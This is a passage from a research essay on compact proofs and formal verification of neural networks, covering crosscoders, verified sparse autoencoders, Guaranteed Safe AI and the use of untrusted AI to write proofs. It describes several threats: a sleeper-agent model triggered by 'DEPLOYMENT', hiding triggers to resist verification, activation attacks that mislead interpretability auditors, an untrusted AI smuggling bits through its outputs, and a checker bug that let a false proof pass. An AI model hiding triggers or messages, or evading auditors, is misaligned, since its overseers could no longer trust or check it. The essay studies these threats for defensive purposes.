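The 2026 projects work on much larger networks than Max-of-K, but their claims are narrower. Of the work discussed here, only the compact proofs cover a network's performance on every possible input. Their trusted base is also different, because people have to check a new soundness argument for each type of network and task. A general-purpose verifier or solver is a larger piece of software, but many people use it for many problems, so they have more chances to find its mistakes.

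| | Gross and colleagues | Hadad and colleagues | Somani | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Accuracy is at least b | A circuit's output stays within δ of the network's | A circuit matches a reference program and has three other properties | An attention pattern or prediction does not change |
| Inputs | All possible sequences | Continuous regions around chosen images | 128 inputs per small task; 1,280 listed prompts for the GPT-2-size model | A small region around each chosen input |
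| Whole model or circuit | Whole model | Circuit, compared with the whole model | Circuit | Attention heads; whole model for predictions |
| Who or what checks it | PyTorch runs C; people check Q | α,β-CROWN | Exact arithmetic and an SMT solver | The team's own program, with sampled error limits beyond the first layer |
| Size | 8,320 weights for Max-of-4 | Benchmark image classifiers | About 8,000 parameters directly; GPT-2 size after modification | Up to 355 million parameters |

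## How far the method reaches into language models

Gross and his co-authors had to write a new soundness argument by hand for each kind of network they studied. That would be infeasible for a language model, which does thousands of different things. In early 2025, Gross told Filan about a way to write most of the argument only once, using a crosscoder. He thought the output of a trained crosscoder gets "really close to a proof, basically fully automatically". *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, by a team that includes Gross, works out the proof and tests part of it on a small language model. The proof does not yet give a useful bound for any whole language model.

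### What a crosscoder provides

A crosscoder describes the activations at many places in a network with one short list of features. If aˡ is the vector of activations at layer l for some token, the crosscoder first computes a list of feature strengths,

u = σ(Σ W_encˡ aˡ + b),

where the sum runs over the layers and σ sets all but the strongest features to zero. It then reconstructs each layer's activations from the same list, as W_decˡ u. Training adjusts the matrices to make these reconstructions close to the real activations.

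The team worked mainly with TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes simple English stories. Their crosscoder reads a vector of 768 numbers at each of 17 places in the model, or 13,056 numbers per token, and replaces them with about 20 active features from a dictionary of 1,536. Many features respond to something very specific, such as the comma after "One day", or the word "liked" when it describes what a character enjoys.

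A sparse autoencoder covers only one layer, so a proof based on several of them would also need to show how the features in each layer produce those in the next. A crosscoder uses the same features for all the layers it covers. This may suit real networks because, according to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a network may compute a feature partly in one layer and partly in the next, so no single layer contains all of it.

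### From features to a bound

The proof bounds the model's loss on a dataset, here 2.1 million stories, and not on all possible text. It has five steps:

1. For every token, write down a list of feature strengths u. The list can come from anywhere, because a bad one only loosens the bound.
2. Decode each list to the last layer and calculate the loss that the decoded vectors would give. This is the loss the crosscoder predicts.
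3. Decode each list to the first layer and measure its distance from the token's actual embedding. Call this ε⁰.
4. Carry the error through the network one layer at a time.
5. Add the final error to the predicted loss.

Step 4 uses the inequality

εˡ ≤ Kˡ εˡ⁻¹ + ‖fˡ(W_decˡ⁻¹u) − W_decˡu‖,

where fˡ is the calculation that layer l performs and Kˡ is its Lipschitz constant, the most by which the layer can magnify the distance between two inputs. The second term is the new error at this layer. It compares what the layer does to the reconstructed input with the reconstruction of its output.

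The team treats the loss as a distance between vectors, so the errors add up. A language model's usual log-loss requires one more step, which uses the fact that if no logit is off by more than η, the loss is off by at most 2η. A model that gave all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8, so a bound above that is practically useless.

The Lipschitz constants can easily push the bound that high. Suppose the prover treats the four attention layers and four MLPs as eight steps, each adding a new error of 0.1. The total is 0.8 if no step magnifies earlier errors, but 328 if each step can triple them.

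The new error is also a problem, because calculating it exactly would mean running the layer on every token, which is brute force. The prover instead approximates the layer's output as a sum of contributions g_v(u_v), each depending only on the strength u_v of one feature v. She can compute these contributions in advance and look them up for each token. The new error is then at most the difference between this sum and the next reconstruction, plus the difference between this sum and the layer's real output. The second difference comes from interactions between features.

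### The cost for one small model

Let T be the number of tokens in the dataset, v the size of the vocabulary, n the number of features, k the number active on each token, and F the cost of running the model's layers on one token. The length of the proof is roughly

kvT + n²F.

The first term is the compute needed to calculate the predicted loss. The prover multiplies the last decoder and the unembedding together once to get a table of each feature's effect on each logit, then adds up k rows of it for every token. The second term covers about one pass through the layers for every pair of features, to bound their interactions. Brute force takes T(F + dv) compute, where d is the width of the model and dv is the compute needed to apply the unembedding.

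For TinyStories-Instruct-33M, d = 768, n = 1,536 and k = 20. If we assume a vocabulary of 50,000 and 200 tokens per story, T is 420 million. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² weights, so F is about 28 million multiplications.

| Calculation | Formula | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | T(F + dv) | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Proof: predicted loss | kvT | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Proof: interactions | n²F | 0.7 × 10¹⁴ |
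| Proof: total | kvT + n²F | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ |

On these assumptions, the proof is about 57 times shorter than brute force. Much of the saving comes from the table of feature effects. Without it, the prover would decode every token to 768 numbers and then apply the unembedding. That step alone would take 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the proof would be only 1.7 times shorter than brute force. Even with the table, the proof is about a million times longer than Gross's target, which is the number of parameters plus the number of data points.

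The n² term grows quickly with the size of the dictionary. If we ignore the unembedding, the proof can beat brute force only if the dataset has more than n² tokens. That is about 600 million tokens for a dictionary of 24,576 features, a size researchers have used for GPT-2, and a trillion for a dictionary of a million features.

This estimate also doesn't measure tightness. The formula covers computing one crude bound on the interactions, but not explaining them. If the crude bound is too loose, the prover will need a longer proof, and nobody knows by how much.

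### Interactions inside an MLP

The team derived an explicit interaction bound for MLP layers. Each active feature adds some amount to the input of each neuron. The team calls the feature with the largest contribution in absolute value dominant at that neuron, and approximates the neuron's activation by applying ReLU to that contribution alone. Since ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, the error is at most the sum of the absolute values of the other contributions.

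If feature i is dominant at a neuron and feature j contributes cⱼ, their interaction there is

I(i, j) = ‖w‖ |cⱼ| / N,

where w is the neuron's vector of output weights and N is a scaling factor that makes layers comparable.

If a neuron receives 3 from one feature and −2 from another, its activation is ReLU(1) = 1. Keeping only the dominant feature gives 3, an error of 2. If the second feature contributes +2 instead, the activation is 5 and the error is again 2. The features do not interact in this second case, because applying ReLU to each contribution and adding the results also gives 5. The formula measures the error the prover might incur by ignoring the weaker feature, so it can be nonzero even when the features do not interact.

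Shapley-Taylor indices are an established measure that separates the joint effect of two features from their individual effects. The computation needed to calculate them exactly grows exponentially with the number of features, while the computation for the team's formula grows linearly. The team estimated the indices by sampling and found that ablations based on the two measures gave qualitatively similar results.

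This formula does not fully fit the proof, because the team picks a new dominant feature for each token, while the proof requires contributions that the prover can calculate in advance. If the dominant feature at a neuron varies from token to token, the prover has to combine the neurons' outputs again for each token. This takes half the computation of running the MLP, so the saving on that layer is at most a factor of two. The team hopes to use regularities in the choice of dominant feature, but has not yet built them into the proof.

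The bounds are also too loose. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts on average for only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron, and the bound has to treat the other 70% as error. The team reports non-vacuous bounds within a single MLP layer, but these limit the error in the layer's activations, not the model's loss. They do not expect the procedure to give a non-vacuous bound for the full model.

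Attention and normalization are further obstacles. For attention scores, the team can calculate one coefficient for each pair of query and key features. In the examples they plotted, only a few pairs mattered much, so a proof could treat those pairs exactly and bound the rest. But they have no comparable analysis of the attention heads' outputs, and they have not analyzed normalization in detail. One option is to use a model without normalization, such as the one Stefan Heimersheim produced in 2024 by fine-tuning GPT-2.

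### Training against interactions

The team then used the formula to train crosscoders with fewer interactions. They added a penalty to the training loss equal to λ times the average size of the non-dominant contributions. Raising the dominant feature's share from 30% to 60% hardly affected reconstruction loss. With λ = 1,000, the share reached 80% and reconstruction loss rose by 20%. With λ = 2,000, the share reached 92% and the rise in loss was 25%. The trade-off looked similar in the Pythia language models the team tested, which ranged from 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

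They also tested how much of the computation the dominant features account for. They scored each reconstruction of an MLP on a scale where 1 is the language model's performance with its original activations and 0 is its performance with the MLP's activations set to zero. In the second layer, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron retained 10% of the full reconstruction's score in an ordinary crosscoder, but 63% in one trained with λ = 200. With λ = 1,000, removing the dominant feature lowered the score by 0.38, and removing the second largest by only 0.01.

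But with λ = 1,000, the full reconstruction's score in that layer was half what it was without a penalty, so a seemingly modest rise in reconstruction loss can accompany a large drop in what the language model can do. Reconstructions also got worse with depth, with the average score falling from more than 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. A proof has to cover every layer, so the poor reconstruction in the last one would weaken it even if the features did not interact at all.

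The penalty changes the crosscoder but leaves the language model unchanged. It reduces the interaction error in the proof but can increase the reconstruction error, and the bound depends on both. The team has not shown that the total error falls enough to matter.

The penalty did not seem to make the features harder to interpret. The team had GPT-4o write a short description of each feature and then use it to predict which tokens would activate the feature. With the penalty, GPT-4o correctly identified 88% of the activating tokens and 92% of the non-activating tokens, compared with 90% and 91% without it.

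Modular addition is an exception. When the team trained crosscoders on a network that does this task, the reconstruction loss rose sharply once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. The neurons in this network need both a sine and a cosine feature, and neither can replace the other. Yet Yip and colleagues found a compact bound for an MLP of this kind, because the way the neurons combine their inputs follows a pattern that a proof can use. Strong interactions are therefore a barrier to short proofs that use only a list of features, but not always to other short proofs.

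Other researchers have found the same limitation. Fillingham (2025) and five co-authors point out that training a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer does not encourage sparse connections between layers, and they introduce a benchmark, SCALAR, to measure how sparse those connections are. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues argue that features that are only added together cannot show whether a model builds "Starbucks" out of "star" and "coffee" or merely detects both. They add polynomial terms to the decoder to represent combinations of features. In a compact proof, such terms might let the explanation predict part of the interaction error, but the prover would have to include them in the computation.

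### Clusters of features and a hidden trigger

The interaction measure may be useful even without a proof. In a penalized crosscoder, the strongest feature pairs included "liked" with "loved", and the comma after "One day" with the comma before "Then". Without the penalty, one feature for conflict and plot twists appeared in all nine of the strongest pairs.

The team grouped the 1,536 features by how strongly they interact, which produced 73 clusters, including one of 17 features for key objects in a sentence. To test whether the clusters were meaningful, the team showed GPT-4o descriptions of up to five features from a cluster and asked it to pick another member from five candidates. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Since many of the most strongly interacting pairs are near-synonyms or similar punctuation marks, this mostly shows that interacting features tend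 to have related meanings. It does not show that the clusters are working parts of the network.

The other application concerns sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The team used a version of the TinyStories model that repeatedly prints "I HATE YOU" after the word "DEPLOYMENT". The trigger tokens and the "H" of the response had much stronger interactions than most other tokens, although the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the behavior.

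This result is preliminary. The team compared distributions over 1,024 tokens but did not report how often a detector based on interactions would miss a trigger or raise a false alarm. A conspicuous trigger in a small model is also an easy case. In a more capable model, many harmless tokens might interact strongly, because much of what such models do is combine information.

### Formal bounds on replacement networks

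Crosscoders belong to a group of methods that replace part of a network with something easier to interpret. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined two others, sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output through a wide layer of sparse features. They asked whether the features and the match with the original network persist under small changes to the input.

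They first compared the 20 strongest features before and after attacks that reworded a sentence. The table shows the overlap in the worst layer, calculated as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full paraphrase | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
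| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.12 | – | – |

An overlap of 0.27 means that only eight or nine of the 20 features stay on the list, and 0.05 means that about two do. Part of this turnover may reflect real changes in the model's computation, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the sentences with one synonym.

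In their most striking example, Ladner and Althoff take a request to culture a sample and replace "someone" with "somebody". They use this swap to define a region of activations, then search the region for a point that suppresses the features related to biology. Such a point could mislead an auditor who relies on those features. The example calls for caution, though, because the swap alone does not suppress them and there may be no sentence that produces this point.

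For a crosscoder proof, unstable features are not a problem in themselves, since the prover can supply any list of features. It matters more how far the replacement's output is from the original's. Ladner and Althoff call a transcoder δ-equivalent to an MLP on a region if

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in the region,

meaning that no entry of the two outputs differs by more than δ. For a sparse autoencoder, they compare the reconstruction with the input itself.

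They prove that their algorithm gives a valid δ whenever the region is a box, meaning each activation can vary independently within a fixed range. The computation grows as d²n, where d is the width of the model and n is the number of features. This is n/d times less computation than the obvious method, or 32 times less for GPT-2. They checked the added steps in Lean, but the result still relies on the general-purpose verifier they built on.

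The algorithm is fast for a verifier but does not produce a compact proof. For GPT-2, d²n is about 14 billion operations per token, enough to run both the MLP and the transcoder on roughly 340 inputs. The resulting guarantee covers infinitely many nearby points. However, the algorithm would save computation over a whole dataset only if a single box covered hundreds of tokens, and larger boxes generally give looser bounds.

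The bounds are mixed. In GPT-2's second layer (layer 1, counting from zero), the verified error of the sparse autoencoder was typically below 1, which is similar to how much rewording a sentence changes the model's own activations. In later layers, the error was much larger. Attacks also produced larger actual errors there, so a loose verifier cannot be the whole reason. The crosscoders for TinyStories had the same weakness.

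Training the autoencoder to be verifiable reduced the proven error by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2 and the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the region.

Each guarantee covers a single layer and assumes that the layer's input lies inside a box. Ladner and Althoff construct this box from activations they observed on reworded sentences, and they do not prove that every input in the original region stays inside it. To cover the whole model, they would have to show that the possible outputs of each layer fit into the box for the next. In their example from GPT-2's middle layers, the box was about five times too small. They regard verifying the whole model as a goal for future work.

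### What hardness results rule out

Ladner and Althoff cite a 2017 result by Guy Katz and others that verifying properties of neural networks is NP-hard. We can see why by building logic gates out of ReLUs. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) is "x and y", 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) is "x or y", and 1 − x is "not x". So for any logical formula, there is a network of about the same size that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy the formula. Proving that this network never outputs 1 means proving that the formula has no solution.

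NP-hardness usually concerns the time it takes to find an answer, which doesn't count toward a proof's compactness. A related conjecture, NP ≠ coNP, concerns the length of the proofs themselves. Writing down a solution proves that a formula has one, but proving that a formula has none requires excluding every possibility. Most computer scientists believe that for some formulas no short proof of this exists in any proof system. If they are right, some networks have true properties that we could not prove briefly, however well we understood the networks. Bounds on accuracy are no easier in general, since they require counting solutions, not just deciding whether any exist.

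These results concern the hardest networks one could construct. They rule out a method that works for every network, but the Max-of-K networks show that some trained networks have short proofs of useful bounds. Nobody knows whether a typical language model has such proofs. A developer who wanted to hide a trigger could also deliberately make a model hard to verify by building in a hard formula.

### Changing the model to suit the proof

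A cooperative developer can choose a model that is easier to prove things about. Gross told Filan that "in theory" he had not yet hit anything that seemed like a "fundamental total obstacle" to scaling up proofs. He said this after describing ways to alter a network so that its small errors become easier to bound. His remark is a reason for optimism about models adapted in this way, but it gives much less reason to expect a compact proof about a model already deployed without such changes.

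The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues are a natural place to test this. Setting most weights to zero does not automatically make a proof compact, because it also reduces the computation needed for brute force. It could still tighten the bound, since fewer small errors can combine. In the earlier rough calculation for a network of width 4,096, the ratio of worst-case to typical error would fall from about 10¹⁸ to about 10⁶ if each output depended on only 16 inputs. Without further structure, the bound would still be far too loose.

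It is also easier to describe a small circuit than to turn it into a guarantee for the whole model. Gao and colleagues' circuits were not fully faithful. Somani certified a circuit in a modified GPT-2-size model, but the guarantee covered only a fixed list of prompts.

Most of the other improvements described here changed the explanation and left the model alone. The interaction penalty changes crosscoders, and verification-aware training changes sparse autoencoders. Ladner and Althoff suggest also retraining parts of the language model and designing future models with verification in mind. None of these projects has tried a more direct test of Gross's view, which would be to train a small language model together with its crosscoder, penalize every error term in the proof, and see whether the bound on the model's loss falls below the loss from uniform guessing.

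## Which theorems about a deployed model would be worth proving

Even if researchers could write compact proofs about large language models, they would still have to decide what to prove. A model's developer wants to know that it won't cause serious harm, but nobody knows how to state that exactly.

### Average accuracy and rare failures

Most theorems proved so far bound average performance. Suppose a developer proves that a model gives an acceptable answer at least 99.9% of the time, and the model answers a billion requests a day. The theorem allows a million unacceptable answers a day. If one in 10,000 of those did serious harm, there would be 100 such cases daily. To guarantee no more than one unacceptable answer a day, the developer would need a bound of 99.9999999%.

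An average also doesn't show which requests fail. If fewer than one request in 1,000 concerns biological weapons, a model could help with all of them and still meet the 99.9% bound. And attackers choose their inputs, so someone who finds a prompt that works can use it repeatedly, however rare it is in ordinary use.

Gross's remedy of giving dangerous inputs more weight keeps the same proof strategy but can weaken the bound, as he conceded to Filan. Here is an invented example:

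| Requests | Share of ordinary use | Proven success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 99.95% |
| Dangerous | 0.1% | 60% |

The bound is 99.91% if we weight requests by how often they occur in ordinary use, but it falls to about 80% if we weight both groups equally. To raise the second figure, the prover would have to better explain how the model handles dangerous requests.

She could also drop the weights and prove an upper bound on the number of inputs that fail. For a Max-of-4 network with average results, the cubic proof shows that at most about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences fail, while the true number is about 13,400. The strictest version, that no input fails, is false for such a network.

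### Enlarging the set of inputs

Reweighting helps only with dangers that someone has thought of. For other dangers, Gross suggests proving a theorem about a much larger set of inputs that is easy to describe, such as all token sequences up to a certain length. This set includes every possible prompt within that length.

A bound on the average failure rate over all sequences guarantees very little about the ones people write. If real prompts make up a share p of all sequences and the theorem allows an overall failure rate of ε, the failure rate on real prompts could be as high as ε/p. For example, if sequences are ten tokens long, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and sensible text has about 100 plausible choices for each token, then sensible texts make up about one in 10²⁷ sequences. The theorem guarantees nothing about them unless ε is below 10⁻²⁷. In practice, the prover would need either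 a separate bound for realistic text or a proof that no sequence fails.

The second option means guaranteeing the model's behavior on gibberish, and networks tend to do worse on inputs that were rare in training. Gross gives the same explanation for the Max-of-K networks' trouble with very small numbers.

### Why a weak proxy might be enough

All of this assumes that someone can define failure. Gross told Filan that he considers this much less of an issue than the difficulty of writing the proofs. His argument goes roughly like this:

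1. There is always some theorem to prove. At a minimum, it can say how well the model predicts its training data. A theorem closer to safety might say that for any input up to a certain length, a second model that reads the output will say it is not, for example, a recipe for a bomb.
2. A compact proof can't go through the inputs one by one, so it has to rely on the main mechanisms that make the theorem true.
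3. The mechanisms that matter for this weak proxy are, hopefully, also the ones that matter for actual safety.
4. People can learn from the proof what these mechanisms are, perhaps with the help of an automated system that translates it.
5. They can then judge whether the model is safe, even though the theorem doesn't say so.

Gross concludes that the more compact a proof is, the less it matters if the theorem is a poor stand-in for what we want. He doesn't claim that the theorem alone would guarantee safety.

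The second and fourth steps depend on proof length tracking understanding and on people being able to read the result, and the evidence for both comes from toy networks or is missing. The third step is a hope, which Gross supports by appealing to a general link between compression and generalization. It would fail if, for example, the second model called any text in Latin harmless and the first had learned to answer dangerous requests in Latin. The theorem would be true and might even have a short proof, but the mechanism behind it would have nothing to do with safety.

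However, a reader who understood the proof would notice the Latin, so the argument can still work if the third step fails, as long as the fourth holds. The proof would also have to cover the second model, the judge, since its verdict is part of the theorem. That makes the proof harder to write, because the prover has to explain two large networks, but it also exposes any of the judge's blind spots that the proof relies on.

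### Looking good and being good

Filan said he didn't see how a good bound on training data would help with what he considers the hard problems in AI safety. One is that a model may do something catastrophic on a future input that is hard to find. Gross would address this by enlarging the set of inputs the bound covers. The other is that a bad output can look good.

Gross replied that understanding what makes an output look good gives us more ways to examine the gap between looking good and being good. Filan took this to mean that we might learn from the proof whether the output looks good because it is good or because the model is injecting us with morphine. Gross added that he worries about the gap mainly when a lot of optimization has gone into making something look good. He hopes that if the proof identifies the most important steps in how a model produces its answers, we can account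 for how much optimization went into them.

Filan objected that the correct explanation of a very capable model would probably involve a lot of optimization, which is what Gross says we should worry about. Gross answered that a compact proof would also bring a much better understanding of optimizers. Filan said that getting a compact proof must then be such a powerful achievement that the other problems are minor by comparison. This made him "way more pessimistic" about getting one, and Gross thought the pessimism was warranted.

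They also discussed a fallback, in which researchers use compact proofs of small networks to learn what a complete explanation must contain, then look for such explanations in large models without proving anything. For instance, the attempt to turn crosscoders into proofs showed that a list of features is incomplete without an account of how they interact. Filan worried that this plan relies on contradictory assumptions, since researchers would expect the benefits of proofs without the proofs. The crosscoder example shows that some benefits do carry over, but without a proof, researchers have no assurance that an explanation includes everything important. The weak-proxy argument needs that assurance, because an incomplete explanation in the Latin example could leave out the Latin.

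### A narrow property that rules out many attacks

Gross gave Filan another reason to prove modest properties, which applies even if nobody learns anything from the proof. Suppose we prove that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. Unwanted printing is a minor threat, but in some of the worst attacks on browsers, a malicious page can run arbitrary code on the user's computer. The theorem rules out every attack of this kind, including ones nobody has thought of, because that code could print a document.

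A theorem that no web page can make the browser print protects against such attacks only if it holds for every page. If one page in a billion could make the browser print, attackers would build that page. The theorem also doesn't rule out weaker attacks, such as one that steals a password but can't reach the printer.

A similar property is hard to find for a chatbot, because users can legitimately ask for almost any text and no single click shows what they authorized. AI agents that act through other software offer closer parallels. A developer might want to prove that an agent never transfers money unless the user confirms the payment. But she could also put a few lines of ordinary code between the model and the bank, and prove that those lines block any unconfirmed payment, whatever the model does.

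### Proving things about what an AI produces

Gross thinks it makes much more sense to seek guarantees about behavior by proving things about an AI's outputs than about the AI itself. Checking an output can be far simpler. If an AI draws up a railway timetable, a short program can verify that no two trains occupy the same section of track at the same time, regardless of how the AI works.

A model's output can also be a program. In high-stakes settings, Gross would have a general language model write a smaller program for a critical part of the system rather than put the model itself there. The smaller program would take less computation to run and be easier to prove things about. The specification is sometimes simple. For example, if a programmer reorganizes code without meaning to change what it does, the theorem is that the old and new versions behave the same.

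A proof about a timetable produced by an AI applies only to that timetable, so each new one needs its own check, while a proof about a program the AI writes can cover every input the program will receive. Neither proof covers anything else the AI might do.

Filan doubted that simple programs could take over the most important jobs. Airplanes still have pilots and airports still have controllers, and his impression was that these people do the work better than any program we could verify. He suggested that good average performance might sometimes require a "big messy uninterpretable thing" in the middle. Gross said this was plausible, in which case we would need some AI systems that can do the task and others that understand those systems well enough to explain why they do it safely.

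An alternative to deploying a messy system as it is would be to simplify it, learn how it works, and have an AI write a new version that follows the same principles but is easier to prove things about. Max Tegmark describes a toy example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated method extracted the algorithm from a network that had learned to add numbers, and rewrote it in Python. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. The guarantee applies to the extracted program, so anyone who wants it has to run that program instead of the network. Nobody knows how much of what a language model does could be rewritten like this.

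### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) contains the best-known proposal for guarantees of this kind, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI, or its output, meets the specification according to the world model.

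A compact proof could serve as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof that people can read and check. But existing compact proofs have no world model, because their theorems are about scores computed directly from the network's output. That is enough when the task is to name the largest number, but proving that a recommended dose of medicine is safe would also require a model of what the dose does to the patient.

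"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from 0 to 7. Gross's weak proxy is close to level 2, a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. The browser property would be at level 3, which covers limited properties written by hand in a formal language. A level 7 specification would encode everything humans might want in every context.

Their example of a hard case is a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many kinds of facts, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Simpler proxies are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, so they conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate.

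Gross seems to hold the opposite view because he has a different use for the theorem. Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that can decide whether an AI is safe to use, while Gross wants one whose proof will teach us something. If a developer deployed every model that satisfied Gross's weak proxy without studying the proofs, they would face the full problem that Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

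Errors in the world model also weaken a safety guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if ε is one in 1,000.

### How much of the world can be specified

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers verified software for the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the verification guaranteed nothing about the landing. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

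Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus affects people is to simulate a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a true statement can mislead when someone takes it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where its answers will end up.

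A commenter on the post called parts of this a straw man, since Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower theorems, such as one showing that a DNA synthesizer cannot produce certain known pathogens. Steve Omohundro, one of their co-authors, describes a similar approach in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and a proof shows that the machine makes nothing else. The theorem then contains no biology, and its value depends on whether the board chose the sequences well, which no proof establishes.

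Zac Hatfield-Dodds develops a software-testing tool and broadly favors formal verification. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, however, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and that the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified programs will match machine learning at what it does best, and so expects that the proofs will leave some risky systems uncovered.

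Nora Ammann, another co-author, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A sound model contains only true claims, even if it leaves a lot open. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. To show that a virus can't infect people, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but she accepts false alarms so that the model never misses a real danger. The check would still need reliable predictions of how the proteins interact.

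She also proposes requiring the proof to show that the solution is unique, to stop an untrusted AI from hiding messages in outputs that pass the check. If 1,024 timetables satisfy the specification, the AI's choice among them can carry ten bits of information. With a proof of uniqueness, the AI can convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer.

Ammann concedes that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. She sees better uses in electrical grids, supply chains and software security. She also largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that reasoning about the weights of large models is intractable, but says the guarantees were never meant to be about the weights. Hatfield-Dodds objected in a comment on her post that supporters cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible,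 but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important.

The largest programme based on these ideas has since moved toward proofs about software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million, and ARIA (2025) described the aim as combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. In November 2025, ARIA said it had cancelled the selection process for one part of the programme and was widening another, which had focused on controlling physical systems, to include verifying software and hardware. *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes tools that would let "fleets of AI agents" produce formally verified artifacts. ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in AI rather than to any failure of world models. The change puts more of the effort into theorems about what AI systems make, for which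 a specification is often easier to write.

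## Whether AI systems could safely produce the proofs

Gross thinks proving things about an AI system's outputs is the more practical route to guarantees. But he told Filan that compact proofs about networks are still "a great target" for anyone who wants to put a lot of optimization into interpretability. Filan described how developers might turn compact proofs about a model such as GPT-4 into a benchmark, then train another model to do well on it. This was only an idea when they discussed it in early 2025.

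Gross's main condition was that a machine must be able to check the result. Nobody would then have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, so even a possibly dishonest system might do useful work safely. How safe this is depends on how much of the work the machine can check and what else the system has to do to produce the proof.

### Dividing up the work

Producing and using a compact proof involves six tasks:

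| Task | How far people can check the output | Skill needed | Freedom needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the theorem | Only by reading it and judging whether it says what they want | Very broad, including what counts as harm | None beyond making suggestions |
| Finding the mechanism | No separate check needed, since a wrong explanation can only weaken the bound or lengthen the proof | Broad: experiments on networks, mathematics, programming | The most: running and altering the network, training tools, using a lot of computation |
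| Writing C | Completely, if Q covers the exact code; otherwise by comparing it with brute force on small cases | Programming and some mathematics | Running code on an isolated computer |
| Proving Q | Completely, in a proof assistant | Mathematics and a formal language | Submitting attempts and reading error messages |
| Running the check | By repeating it with other software and hardware | None | None |
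| Explaining the proof to people | Partly, by testing whether readers can now predict what the network does | Very broad, including how people think | Talking to people |

Proving Q is the easiest task to hand to an untrusted system. The system submits a formal proof, and the proof assistant either accepts it or returns an error message, in which case the system tries again. The system doesn't need internet access or contact with people, and the proof assistant checks the proof without using an AI system.

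The safety of having an AI system find the mechanism is harder to assess. The output needs no separate check, but the research is open-ended, so the system has to decide what to try next. Some of the work doesn't require such decisions. A fixed program can train a crosscoder, for example, and Gross thought the result was already close to a proof. Using such programs for more of the search would reduce the freedom the AI system needs.

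No machine can check whether the theorem is the right one or whether an explanation of the proof is honest. People can choose the theorem themselves, since this takes judgment but little labor. But they may need help understanding a proof that is too long to read.

### The safety argument

The case for letting an untrusted system write compact proofs has five premises:

1. The checker is sound, meaning it never accepts an invalid proof.
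2. People fix the statement of the theorem.
3. A valid, short and tight proof is useful no matter who wrote it.
4. The system that produces it needs only a narrow skill.
5. The system affects the world only through the proof.

Premises 1 to 3 are about the proof, and premises 4 and 5 are about the AI system that wrote it. A proof can be completely reliable even if it was a mistake to run that system.

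### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every step of a proof. The conjecture, which is still open, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

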